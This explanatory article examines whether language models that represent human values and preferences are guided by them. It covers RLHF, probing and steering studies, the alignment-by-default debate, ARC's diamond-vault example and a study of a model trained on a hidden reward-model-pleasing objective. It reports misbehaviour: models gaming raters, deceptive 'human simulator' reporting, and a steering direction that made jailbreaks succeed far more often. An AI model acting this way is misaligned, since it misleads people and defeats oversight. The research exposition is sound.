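# How advanced AI systems come to represent and fulfil human preferences

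## What it means for an AI system to represent and to fulfil a preference

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. This has always been hard partly because nobody can write down everything a person cares about in a form a machine could use. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have changed this part of the problem. Developers train them on trillions of words of human writing, much of it about what people want, and then on people's judgements of the models' answers. A system trained this way can often predict quite well what somebody asking for help wants. Researchers disagree about whether such a prediction leads the system to do what the person wants.

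### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) that turn an input into an output. Developers build one in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes for policymakers. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and these steps repeat for weeks or months. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) reports that one current model, Claude Opus 5, was trained on more than ten trillion tokens, including those used in later stages.

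Pretraining needs no labels for what people want. But a system can more easily continue a sentence that begins "Mum says she's fine on her own, but every time I get up to leave she" if it has learned something about lonely parents. What it learns takes the form of *representations*, patterns inside the system that carry information about something and that the system can use.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers first train the model on worked examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens high-scoring behaviour and weakens low-scoring behaviour. For a maths problem or a piece of code, a program can often score the answer by checking it. Other requests have no right answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook on post-training, Nathan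 Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can say which poem is better, but a program has no correct answer to check them against, so developers collect human choices and train on those.

The mix of scores used in training has shifted from human preference towards checkable answers. According to Lambert, the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 worked examples, human comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million examples and a million preference pairs, and added a small run on some 10,000 tasks with checkable answers. The main run of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used checkable problems, and only the final stage added scores for human preference. Developers still use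 human choices. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), which describes the model and its tests, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the paid workers who help improve its models. Still, much of the training behind a current model rewards passing a check, which may have little to do with what any particular person wants.

### Policy, reward, reward model, critic

A thermostat, an example Lambert also uses, can introduce the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The thermostat has to learn to keep a room at 70°F (21°C). It reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a number that is higher when the room is near 70°F. At first it switches the heater at random. Over many rounds, the choices that led to higher numbers become more likely, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm.

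The number is the *reward*. The rule that selects an action in each situation is the *policy*, or actor. In a language model, the prompt is the situation, the answer is the action, and the model that writes the answer is the policy. An engineer can write a thermostat's reward as a formula, but nobody has a formula for how good a letter of condolence is. Developers therefore train a separate *reward model* on human comparisons to give higher scores to the answers people choose, and use its score as the reward. A *critic*, or value function, learns to estimate how much reward is still to come from a given situation. When the heater has just come on in a cold room, the reward at that moment is low, but a good critic gives the situation a high number because the room will soon be warmer.

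The term "value function" is confusing because, as Lambert warns, writers on this subject use "value" for both an estimate of future reward and a moral principle, and do not always say which they mean. *Human values* are the lasting things people care about, such as independence, honesty or the welfare of their children. The critic in a chess program predicts whether the program will win and contains no human values. The two senses may still be connected. Kaj Sotala, in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced as "Defining human values for value learners", argued that no satisfactory definition of human values exists and proposed defining them as mental representations that encode the brain's own value function.

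A *preference* is narrower. It is what a person wants, or would choose between options. A person's stated, revealed and informed preferences can differ. For example, an old woman who lives alone tells her daughter that she doesn't want visitors, which is her stated preference. But she keeps every salesman talking for an hour, which reveals a different preference. She would shut the door on one of those salesmen if she knew what he was up to. That is her informed preference, the choice she would make if she knew the facts.

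The internet text in training data is full of stated preferences. Human comparisons record real choices, but the person choosing is often a paid stranger picking between two answers to somebody else's question. Lambert adds that a rater's preferences can shift while labelling many examples, although the method treats each judgement as independent, and that a reward model reduces many considerations to one number.

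### The carer and the swindler

Suppose an old woman has two weekly visitors, her carer and a dishonest salesman who takes deposits for roof repairs he will never do. Both have studied her closely. They know that she wants to stay in her own house, that she hates being hurried, and that she will agree to almost anything rather than admit she has lost track of the conversation. They would be equally good at predicting what she will say, choose or complain about next week.

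The carer and the swindler both *represent* her preferences, but only the carer is *guided by* them. The swindler pays attention to her wishes because his trade depends on them. If she stops worrying about the roof and starts worrying about the stairs, the carer fits a handrail, and the swindler drops the roof and asks for a deposit on a stairlift. Her new worry changes what both of them do, but the outcome the carer brings about changes with what she wants, while the swindler ends up with her money whatever she wants.

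A system is guided by a person's preference when it chooses its actions to bring about what that person prefers, so that a change in the preference changes the outcome the system works towards. Steering, in which researchers alter a pattern inside a neural network and watch whether the output changes, can show that a representation affects behaviour, but this is not enough to show that the system is guided by the preference. If someone altered the swindler's beliefs about the old woman's wishes, he would change what he tells her, but he would still be trying to swindle her.

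Some awkward cases fall in between. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (Sotala, 2023) mentions a servant and a despot who hate each other. The servant still has to simulate the despot's desires, because the despot punishes bad service. While the threat lasts, the servant passes the carer's test, because if the despot developed a taste for fish, the servant would serve fish. But he does this to avoid punishment, and nobody could learn that by watching him on ordinary days.

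To *fulfil* a preference is to bring about what the person wants. Whether a system has done so depends on the outcome, not on its internal workings. The carer is guided by the old woman's wish to move about safely, but the wish goes unfulfilled if the screws come out of the wall. The thermostat carries no information about her, but it fulfils her preference for a warm sitting room. The swindler also fulfils one of her preferences, because she enjoys the company.

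An AI system that talks to people all day can close the gap between the world and their wishes by changing the wishes. Suppose a swindler talks a woman into wanting a stairlift she has no use for, and then delivers it. She has got what she wants, but whether he fulfilled her preference depends on whether we count her wishes before his visit or after it. Getting what they want also doesn't always do people good. In *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, Bradford Skow examines the theory that satisfying people's desires makes them better off, and notes cases in which, intuitively, it does not. A person can even want to be badly off. A system that fulfilled all of a person's preferences might therefore still not have helped them.

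### Four premises

People who hope that a system's knowledge of human preferences will lead it to act on them need four things to be true:

1. A system that predicts people well enough comes to represent what they value.
2. That representation is simple enough for training to make use of it.
3. Training ties the system's behaviour to that representation, and not to something that merely resembles it.
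4. The tie holds in new conditions, under further training and under stronger optimisation, that is, a harder search for whatever scores best.

The first two are easy to confuse. John Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, separates them with a thought experiment. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so it must contain their values somewhere. But nobody could locate those values in the simulation, and a training process could not use "what these people value" as a target. Premise 2 is that neural networks, unlike that simulation, hold human values in a compact form.

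Premise 3 distinguishes the carer from the swindler. The most likely mistake is for training to target the rating process, meaning the raters, their instructions, their errors and any model that stands in for them. Ratings are useful because what raters approve of usually matches what people want, but the two diverge when the rater cannot see what is going on. If the old woman scored her two visitors, she might well rate the swindler higher. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from the observation that human feedback becomes less reliable as AI systems grow more capable. It proposes modelling what the evaluator believes about the system's behaviour, so that developers can interpret the feedback better. If that observation is right, premise 3 gets harder to secure as systems improve.

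Premise 4 concerns time and pressure. A swindler may do two small jobs honestly to win the old woman's trust. A sincere carer may change after a few years under a manager who pays by the number of visits. A test of behaviour on the day training ends would miss both the swindler's deceit and the carer's later change.

Four accounts of how an AI system might come to act on human preferences differ in which premises they rely on most. *Alignment by default* is the hypothesis that ordinary training methods yield systems that pursue human values without any special solution. Wentworth considers premise 1 nearly certain and gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction holds human values in a simple form. If they do, he gives a 10 to 20% chance that later training connects behaviour to that form. Multiplying these gives 7 to 14%, in line with his overall estimate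 of about 10%, which he roughly halves for the long term. These numbers are one person's guesses from 2020, before ChatGPT, and are of little use as odds today. But they show that he was least confident in premise 3, the connection to behaviour, so the account depends most on that premise.

The *reward model* account relies less on what a network learns in pretraining. Developers deliberately build a model of preferences and train the policy against its score, so they know where the representation is and can easily support premise 2. The account then depends mainly on premises 3 and 4. The score has to track what people want, not just what raters tend to choose, and it has to keep doing so as the policy searches for higher-scoring answers. Lambert himself calls the score a "proxy reward for human preferences", a measurable stand-in for what people want.

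Seth Herd, a computational neuroscience researcher, proposes the *critic* account in *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023). Herd suggests that what humans call their values may be largely the output of a critic in the brain, which estimates the future reward attached to things as abstract as freedom. If an AI system had a powerful critic of this kind, developers would have one place to read, and perhaps edit, what the system pursues. The account depends on premise 2 and on the claim that the critic governs behaviour, which belongs to premise 3. Herd says the account does not address how such values might shift later, so premise 4 stays unsupported.

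Sotala uses *preference fulfilment* to mean a drive to see others get what they want, according to one's simulation of them. On his account, anyone who can deal with other people already runs such simulations, and caring about someone takes only one more component, which makes it rewarding in itself when they get what they want. If that is right, premise 3 might require only a small addition to abilities that developers are building anyway. Sotala also offers some support for premise 4, because fear and envy often override this drive in humans, and an AI system would not need to have either. But the swindler can already simulate the old woman and lacks only the added component, so the argument depends on how readily training would supply it.

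## Whether prediction alone teaches a system what people value

John Wentworth imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would contain their values without showing where in the model those values are. Wentworth calls this missing information the *embedding* of the values. In *Alignment By Default*, he concludes that pointing to values is harder than learning about them.

Put this way, premise 1 is close to trivial for a good enough predictor. Real networks predict people much less well than the simulation would, so someone still has to check whether the premise holds for them. But the argument depends mostly on premise 2.

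### Why a network might have a simple feature for "tree"

Wentworth is hopeful because the same difficulty should arise for trees but in practice doesn't. A molecule-level simulation of a forest contains trees without marking them. Yet when researchers look inside neural networks, they find that "tree" often corresponds to something simple, such as the activity of one neuron or a fixed combination of a few. This happens in networks with different designs and training data, so it can't be a quirk of one system.

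His explanation is that "tree" summarises what matters at a distance. The exact position of each molecule in a tree affects the air next to the bark, but random motion in the air soon wipes out any trace of it. Someone on the far side of a field can learn only coarser things, such as the tree's height or species. In symbols, let X be everything about the tree and Y something far away from it. A summary f(X) is a good abstraction if

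P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

which means that once we know the summary, the remaining detail about the tree tells us nothing more about Y. The abstraction is *natural* if much the same summary works for almost any distant Y. A network has limited room to pass information from one layer to the next, so it does well to compute such summaries and drop the rest. Different systems should then arrive at similar ones. *Natural abstraction* is the name of this hypothesis, and *Natural Abstraction*, a short online reference entry, includes in it the claim that these summaries are the very concepts people ordinarily use.

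The evidence from image networks is mixed. CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches pictures with text, has a neuron that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, sketches of him and the written word "spider", which is roughly how a person would group them. But some image classifiers learned to predict labels from texture more than shape, whereas most people recognise objects mainly by shape.

Wentworth expects "human" to be a natural abstraction, with values as one component of the summary, in about the way that branching patterns are a component of "tree". Human values seem a poor candidate for a natural abstraction because evolution produced them as a heap of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, but he replies that a tree is also a heap of evolutionary accidents and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He bases his 70% probability of a simple embedding on this argument.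 Much of the remaining doubt was about whether properties of an abstraction behave like the abstraction itself. He also warned that nobody knows what kind of object a representation of human values would be, so researchers might see one and not recognise it.

Wentworth has since said that the essay put this badly. He claims that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions, and he later raised his estimate for this narrower claim to at least 85%. He is agnostic about whether human values themselves are natural abstractions, and his main reason for doubt is that they vary so widely between cultures.

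The correction considerably weakens premise 2. The old woman who lives alone cares about her house, her daughter's visits and not being hurried. On the corrected view, a network should have simple features for houses, visits and hurry, but it may have no simple feature for how much of one she would give up for another. To act on her behalf, a system needs both. A partial answer is that a concept can be unnatural in general and still unavoidable for a system that deals with people. Nobody would invent Finnish grammar independently, but a network that reads enough Finnish will learn it. The theory doesn't settle whether a network would also learn people's trade-offs in a compact form.

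The theory also has weaknesses. In *Natural Abstractions*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) formally proved several of Wentworth's results but criticised the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. They doubted that theory of this kind was a good way to test whether different systems learn the same abstractions. Wentworth largely accepted their complaint that several key claims lacked theoretical support, and conceded that he had been too quick to assume, on intuitions from physics, that the summaries would be short. Premise 2 requires short summaries, so the better evidence has to come from inside trained models.

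### What a probe can read

Most researchers who look for values in language models take their list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His theory has ten basic values: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with values that tend to go together, such as benevolence and universalism, next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides.

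To find a value such as security in a network, researchers usually train a *probe*. At each layer, the network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the list has 3,584 entries. The simplest probe multiplies each entry in the list, *e*, by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant, *b*, to give a score, *w·e + b*. Researchers adjust the weights, *w*, and the constant on labelled texts until high scores go with texts that express the value, then test the probe on new texts.

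If the probe works, the activations contain the information. The probe's simplicity also matters, because a sufficiently powerful program could extract values from the molecule simulation but a weighted sum could not. A working linear probe is therefore some evidence for premise 2 as well as premise 1, at least for whatever the labels captured.

Texts labelled as expressing a value can also differ from the others in topic. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) first asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write texts that did and didn't express security. The positive texts were full of words like "online", "digital" and "financial", and 22 of their 25 most frequent words were missing from the corresponding list for the negative texts. A probe trained on these texts would partly detect computers and banking.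 The researchers then had GPT-4o write a matching negative for each positive text, with the same setting and sentence structure but the opposite conduct, which reduced the number of missing words from 22 to 8. Three people checked a sample of 200 texts across all ten values and judged between 95% and 99% of them suitable.

A harder test is whether a probe trained on abstract language recognises the same value in a story. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BACH-V* on six open models with between three and nine billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They chose ten values, including curiosity, courage and patriotism. For each value, they gathered 400 general statements about it and 400 unrelated sentences, had a model write a short interpretation of each, and trained the probes on these interpretations. They then applied the probes to descriptions of concrete events, including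 news and encyclopaedia text, and to written reasoning about decisions. They illustrate curiosity with a story that never uses the word, about children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it.

In all six models, the probe for a value generally scored higher on texts about that value than on texts about the other nine. The signal was usually strongest in the middle layers. Three leading commercial models rated the same event descriptions for relevance to each value, and their ratings agreed closely with the probes' scores. So the models' activations connect the abstract idea of curiosity with a description of children prying at a diary, a connection that a list of synonyms could not make.

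Probes are still far from exact. *Model vs. User* (2026) uses linear probes for Schwartz's ten values to track a model's values during a conversation. Given one text that expresses a value and one that doesn't, these probes rank the first higher 82 to 84% of the time. Their F1 score, which penalises both missed values and false alarms, is only about 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect detector.

### Value concepts before post-training

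The models studied in BACH-V and by Jin and colleagues had already gone through post-training, so their value features might come mostly from people's feedback and instructions rather than from prediction. Finding out what prediction alone teaches requires studying base models.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, compared base and post-trained versions of the same model, Qwen3.5-9B. They used a finer version of Schwartz's circle with 20 values and collected about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one neutral answer. From samples of these they extracted a direction in the activations for every value. The theory predicts how similar any two directions should be. If two values are *k* steps apart on the circle, the predicted similarity is

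cos(18° × *k*),

or about 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. The researchers then checked how well the ranking of the actual similarities matched the predicted ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

The base model's raw activations matched Schwartz's circle weakly, with a correlation of 0.22, which rose to 0.51 with the best method of extracting the directions. A match that good would almost never arise by chance, though it leaves roughly three quarters of the variation unexplained. Nobody had trained this model on human comparisons or given it Schwartz's circle as a target. In learning to continue text, it had also learned some of the structure psychologists find in human values. This is the most direct evidence for the "prediction alone" form of premise 1.

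In the post-trained version, the two figures fell to 0.13 and 0.33. Post-training is supposed to make a model serve people better, yet here it went with a less accurate representation of their values. This may not matter much, since a model could behave well even with a less accurate representation. Abootorabi and colleagues did not test whether the drop affects how well the model serves its users. They found that the match improves with size within two families of models, which fits the idea that better predictors have better representations. But size is not the only factor. Using one standard extraction method, they got 0.38 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.41 for a Qwen3.5 model about an eighth of its size.

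Jin and colleagues examined the same kind of structure in Llama-2-7b-chat, an older model from Meta. Values that Schwartz groups together had similar directions, as his theory predicts. But security and self-direction, which conflict in his theory, also had similar directions. An old woman and her worried daughter are likely to argue over these two values when the daughter suggests a care home. A model that doesn't clearly separate them could identify both as important and still handle the choice between them poorly.

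These experiments don't address the trade-offs that Wentworth's correction left open. The directions for "security" and "self-direction" represent concepts, and premise 2 seems fairly safe for concepts. What a particular person would choose when the two conflict is a separate fact, and the experiments did not look for a simple representation of it.

### What steering adds

A probe can show that a network's activations carry information about a value, but not that the network uses that information. Steering tests whether a representation can influence the output. Researchers add a multiple of the direction *v* associated with a value to the activations *e* while the model is running, so that *e* becomes *e + αv*. If the answers change in the expected way, the direction has some causal effect on what the model writes.

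Jin and colleagues worked out the smallest push that makes their probe confident that the value is present. If the probe needs a score of *s* to be confident, the push is

(*s* − *w·e* − *b*) / ‖*w*‖,

the shortfall divided by the length of the probe's weight vector. Three human judges found that the steered model put the target value first in 79 to 87% of its answers. When the researchers merely asked the model to play a person with that value, the judges put the figure at 30 to 43%. Steering worked even when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the value. It also did damage. The model's average score on four unrelated exam subjects dropped from 0.476 to 0.272, and recovered to 0.455 only when a separate filter switched the steering off for questions that had nothing to do with values.

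Zhang and colleagues gave a model a situation with two possible actions and steered its choice by changing its activations. Pushing the activations along the direction for a value such as equality made the model more likely to pick the action that fitted that value, and pushing them the other way made it less likely. Steering had a similar effect on whether the model judged a concrete event to be relevant to a value, but no noticeable effect on the same judgement about abstract descriptions. The researchers suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors inside the model.

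It seems at least as likely that steering had little effect on the abstract descriptions because the unsteered model was already nearly certain about them. Almost all were either plainly about the value or plainly not, and the researchers had excluded such clear cases only for events and decisions. Zhang and colleagues note that steering mainly changes the undecided cases. This limits what we can learn from the decision result, because a system's values may well matter most in cases where it is already decided.

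Successfully pushing a model's activations along a direction also doesn't show what that direction represents. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) compared how models express a value with and without instructions to do so. They worked mainly with three open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and checked their conclusions on larger ones. The models answered questions drawn from more than 26,000 that users had asked chatbots, first without instructions and then with an instruction to prize a value such as stimulation. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave an "intrinsic" direction for the uninstructed answers and a "prompted" direction for the instructed ones.

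Steering Qwen2.5-7B with either direction raised its score for the target value on a questionnaire that Schwartz designed for people. On a six-point scale, the average increase across five languages was 1.74 points with the intrinsic direction and 2.21 with the prompted one, although both directions came from English alone. The part that the two directions had in common reproduced the broad layout of Schwartz's circle, which suggests that this part has to do with values themselves.

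After Han and colleagues removed the overlap between the directions, the rest of the intrinsic direction raised the score by only 0.47 points, while the rest of the prompted direction still raised it by 1.62. In a separate test, they subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each value. The ten differences pointed roughly the same way, so the researchers averaged them and used the average to steer responses to requests for harmful help. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the success rate of a set of attacks from 13.3% to 97.2%. The prompted directions apparently also included a general readiness to follow instructions. Someone who tested only the prompted "benevolence" direction might therefore have attributed its whole effect to benevolence, though a fair part of it came from obedience.

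Abootorabi and colleagues found a similar problem. Some steering methods search directly for any direction that produces the desired answers, without comparing activations. These methods worked about as well as the others on the value they targeted, but the directions they found bore almost no relation to Schwartz's circle, and steering along them changed related values unpredictably. With directions that did follow the circle, raising one value tended to raise its neighbours and lower its opposites. That pattern is better evidence of a real value concept than success on a single value.

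### Why this doesn't show that a model acts on people's values

A swindler who visits an old woman would pass both the probing test and the steering test. A probe would find her wish to stay in her house represented in his mind, since he thinks about it constantly. Steering that representation would change his sales pitch without making him honest.

Steering is also limited because researchers push the activations into a state that the model may seldom reach on its own, and then see what it writes. A better test of what the model normally does would be to delete the direction, leave everything else alone and see whether ordinary decisions get worse. The downward pushes in BACH-V come closest to this, and they did change choices. But even a clean deletion would show only that the model uses the concept for something, since a swindler would also do worse at his job if he forgot what his victim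 wanted.

The directions in these studies mostly capture a text that expresses a value, or a model that answers as though it held one, and that value may not be the user's. For example, a model that writes warmly about tradition to a user who dislikes it expresses a value without fulfilling the user's preference. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes a way to steer towards several values at once to suit a particular kind of person, but the method starts from a list of selected target values. The difficult part is working out what this person wants and caring about the answer, and that has to be done separately, if it is done at all. The second half of Wentworth's argument is about how later training might supply it.

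### Values, or talk about values

A sceptic can go further and deny that the probes found values at all. Language models learn from text, and people often write about values, so the features may track how people talk about loyalty or courage and have little to do with what anybody wants.

Some details of the experiments support this suspicion. Zhang and colleagues required every relevant sentence they generated for their training texts to contain the name of the value. GPT-4o then scored each word of the texts from 0 to 6 by how much it brought the value to mind. In their example for patriotism, "loyalty" gets a 3, "nation" a 4 and "patriotism" itself a 6. A probe trained on such scores learns to reproduce word associations. When Jin and colleagues checked which words their directions make more likely, they found "indulge" and "treats" for hedonism and "volunteer" for benevolence.

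Other results rule out a crude version of the objection, however. Directions found in English also work in Korean. When Abootorabi and colleagues reworded all their questions and answers, each method still recovered or missed the circle as before. Han and colleagues also tested their directions on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which a player can lie and grab power. Steering towards power made the model seek power and break ethical rules more often, and steering towards benevolence had the opposite effect. Whatever these features are, they involve more than vocabulary and affect choices, at least those of characters in a game.

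These experiments don't show whether the models represent what people value or only what people say they value. All of them use text, with labels that come from other language models or from judgements about what a text expresses. In ordinary text, what people say they value and what they go on to choose mostly agree, so a feature for one would look like a feature for the other. To distinguish them, researchers would need cases where the two diverge, such as the old woman who says she wants no visitors and then keeps every salesman talking. A feature that tracks stated values would match her statement, while one that tracks what she values would match her behaviour and allow for what she doesn't know about the salesmen. None of the experiments included such a case.

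## How training on feedback could tie behaviour to that knowledge

Long before chatbots, many people who worried about advanced AI expected it to understand human wishes perfectly well but doubted that it would act on them. Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, made this point in an essay about a genie that knows but doesn't care. Programmers have to give a system its goal at the start, when they understand human values imperfectly. The system may later understand those values better than they do, but by then it is pursuing the flawed goal they wrote.

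The genie, like the swindler, represents people's preferences without being guided by them. Premise 3 requires training to tie behaviour to the knowledge.

### Was knowing supposed to be the easy part?

By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 usually did what people meant when they gave it ordinary instructions. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He agreed that they had never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values. But on his reading, they had expected it to be hard both to specify a function that scores outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would and then to get a system to pursue high scores.

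Barnett's evidence includes a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares about the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for fictional AI. The broom obeys, and the fault lies in the instruction, which leaves out everything else Mickey cares about. Barnett reads Bensinger's genie the same way, as caring too much about its goal and not at all about what its makers intended.

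Barnett claimed that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards removing the first difficulty. People can describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome is good, and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. He thought this showed more than understanding, since a system that merely understood might lie or stay silent. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that the second difficulty had gone away.

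Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. On his account, the complexity of human values was always part of the second difficulty, because getting anything into a system's preferences is unreliable, and more so when the thing is complicated.

Barnett accepted another commenter's summary that if human values are complicated, nobody will arrive at them by chance, but that asking GPT what is good is now a very short way to point to them. A sceptic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system that decides and have access to all of that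 system's information.

The sceptic is right that a short description of the target doesn't make a system aim at it. But the replies still matter for training, because if the knowledge of values is inside the network that developers are training, the training process can use it, as it could not use a stranger's opinions.

Some commenters questioned the distinction between predicting and caring. One asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Vojta Kovarik, who shares MIRI's general view, was willing to grant that current models do care about people's preferences. He was unsure whether they also care about other things, whether the caring carries over correctly to new situations, and whether it survives much stronger optimisation. Most of these doubts concern premise 4.

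Barnett's standard is also fairly modest. An average person's verdict on an outcome is a stated preference, and an old woman's neighbours might all approve of the man mending her roof without realising he is a swindler. A system tied to such verdicts would still let him in, though it would be a great improvement on the broom.

The most useful comment on premise 3 restated the problem in terms of simplicity. A capable network already contains a model of nearly everything people write about, including human values. Training favours goals that score well and are simple to specify given that model. So the question is whether "do what people value" is simpler for such a network than other goals that would score as well.

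### Values as a shortcut to the ratings

Wentworth had made a similar argument three years earlier, in the second half of *Alignment By Default*. He starts by assuming, pessimistically, that any data on what people want is only a proxy for it. Suppose raters compare two answers and tend to choose the more confident one. A learner trained only to predict their choices does best by modelling the raters, including their bias towards confident answers. If its behaviour then follows that model, it will sound confident whether or not it is right.

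Wentworth then supposes that the data is so noisy that it fits human values and the rating process equally well. Such data alone doesn't determine which of the two a learner will model. But if the learner starts from a network that already has a simple model of human values from pretraining, using that model is an easy way to predict the ratings fairly well, and the data is too noisy to show that modelling the raters would do better. The learner then ends up using its model of human values to predict ratings that the developers are using as a stand-in for those values.

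In 2020 this was a proposal about how training might go. Developers now routinely train assistants this way, at least in outline, and usually start the reward model from a pretrained network too.

The argument works only if the data is good enough for the learner to find that human values help predict the ratings, but too poor for it to learn how the raters actually decide. Wentworth says there may be no data that meets both conditions. He expects most training objectives to be so far from human values that even a little data would expose the difference. He hopes developers will try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to do what people want.

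That hope brings back the original problem, because developers who keep whatever looks good are raters too. Wentworth considers deception, deliberate or not, the main way his scenario would fail. Repeatedly selecting for what looks right can produce a system that only looks right, and his scenario includes no way to detect this. His estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of success, given a simple model of values, already accounts for this risk.

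He still finds the scenario attractive because a system that had learned to act on its own model of human values would be pursuing something basically correct, whereas methods that build a formula for those values from scratch can at best approximate them. Unfortunately, nobody would know for sure which kind of system they had.

### How quickly the raters give themselves away

A small calculation with invented numbers makes the window easier to think about. A learner has two candidate explanations of its feedback. According to "values", raters choose the answer that better serves what people value, apart from occasional random mistakes. According to "rating process", the feedback is whatever these particular raters, with their habits and blind spots, would choose.

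Suppose "values" starts out 20 bits simpler. A bit is a factor of two in the odds, so before seeing any feedback the learner favours "values" by 2²⁰, or about a million to one. On most comparisons the two explanations predict the same choice and the odds don't move. They move when raters err predictably, for example when they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. Say "rating process" gave the observed choice a probability of 0.9 and "values" gave it 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, so each such item shifts them ninefold towards "rating process". That is

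log₂(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 3.17 bits.

| Predictable errors seen | Odds of "values" to "rating process" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| 3 | 1,438 to 1 |
| 6 | 2 to 1 |
| 7 | 1 to 4.6 |
| 10 | 1 to 3,325 |

Seven errors wipe out a lead of a million to one, or about 20 bits. If 1% of comparisons contain a predictable error, the learner will see seven in about 700 comparisons. Real datasets are far larger. At the same error rate, the comparisons for InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would contain about 330 predictable errors, worth more than 1,000 bits. A 20-bit lead would survive that many comparisons only if raters erred predictably no more than about once in 5,000.

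Random carelessness doesn't do this damage. If a tired rater clicks the wrong button, neither explanation predicted the mistake, so the odds between them don't change. The errors in Wentworth's bad data therefore have to follow no pattern the learner could pick up. But most human errors do follow such patterns. People are predictably swayed by confidence, flattery and length, and they predictably miss what they can't check.

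The window opens only once "values" overtakes cruder rules. A rule such as "raters choose the longer answer" may start out simpler than "values", say by 10 bits. The learner then needs comparisons in which raters chose a shorter, better answer. If each of these favours "values" by the same factor of nine, four would put it ahead. In this toy case, the window exists only if the developer gets four such comparisons before the seventh predictable error.

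### Where the calculation misleads

Training adjusts many weights a little at a time rather than choosing between two complete explanations, so the result can be a mixture, such as "values, except that raters like confidence". Suppose that exception adds 12 bits to "values". Four errors of this one kind would then be enough to justify it, compared with seven for the full "rating process". The resulting system would serve people well in most matters but mislead them when it wasn't sure. That is a real fault, but the system would still be very different from the swindler. If raters have dozens of separate weaknesses, however, the exceptions, at 12 bits each, soon take more than the 20 bits that a general model of the raters adds, and the general model becomes the simpler option again.

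The 1% is also likely to rise. It describes a fixed set of comparisons, but in reinforcement learning the system produces the answers itself, and training strengthens whatever scores well. An answer that exploits a rater's weakness scores well, so the system will tend to produce more of them, although training can't reward an answer that the system never tries.

Nobody has measured the 20-bit lead, and it may not exist. A network that has learned a lot about what people value from human writing has also learned a lot about how people misjudge things, so it may need very little extra to model a hurried rater. "Values" is also hardly a single explanation, since it would have to include people's trade-offs.

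The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, described a closely related problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The owners watch through a camera and want to train the system to answer questions about what it knows, such as whether the diamond is still there. They can supply answers only when they can judge for themselves. The system might learn to report what it knows, or it might learn to be a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that answer. Training can't separate the two while the camera shows the truth. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the simulator will answer that the diamond is safe.

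The human simulator corresponds to the "rating process" in Wentworth's argument. ARC's example also shows that training can go wrong without predictable errors. When the labels are perfect on every question the owners can judge, the simulator still fits all the data, so what the system does about the photograph depends on which way of answering training happened to favour.

### A model trained to please its reward model

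Anthropic researchers have built a language model that aims for high scores from the rating process. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, and invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to their list, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and to Python code with variable names in a style that Python programmers avoid, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

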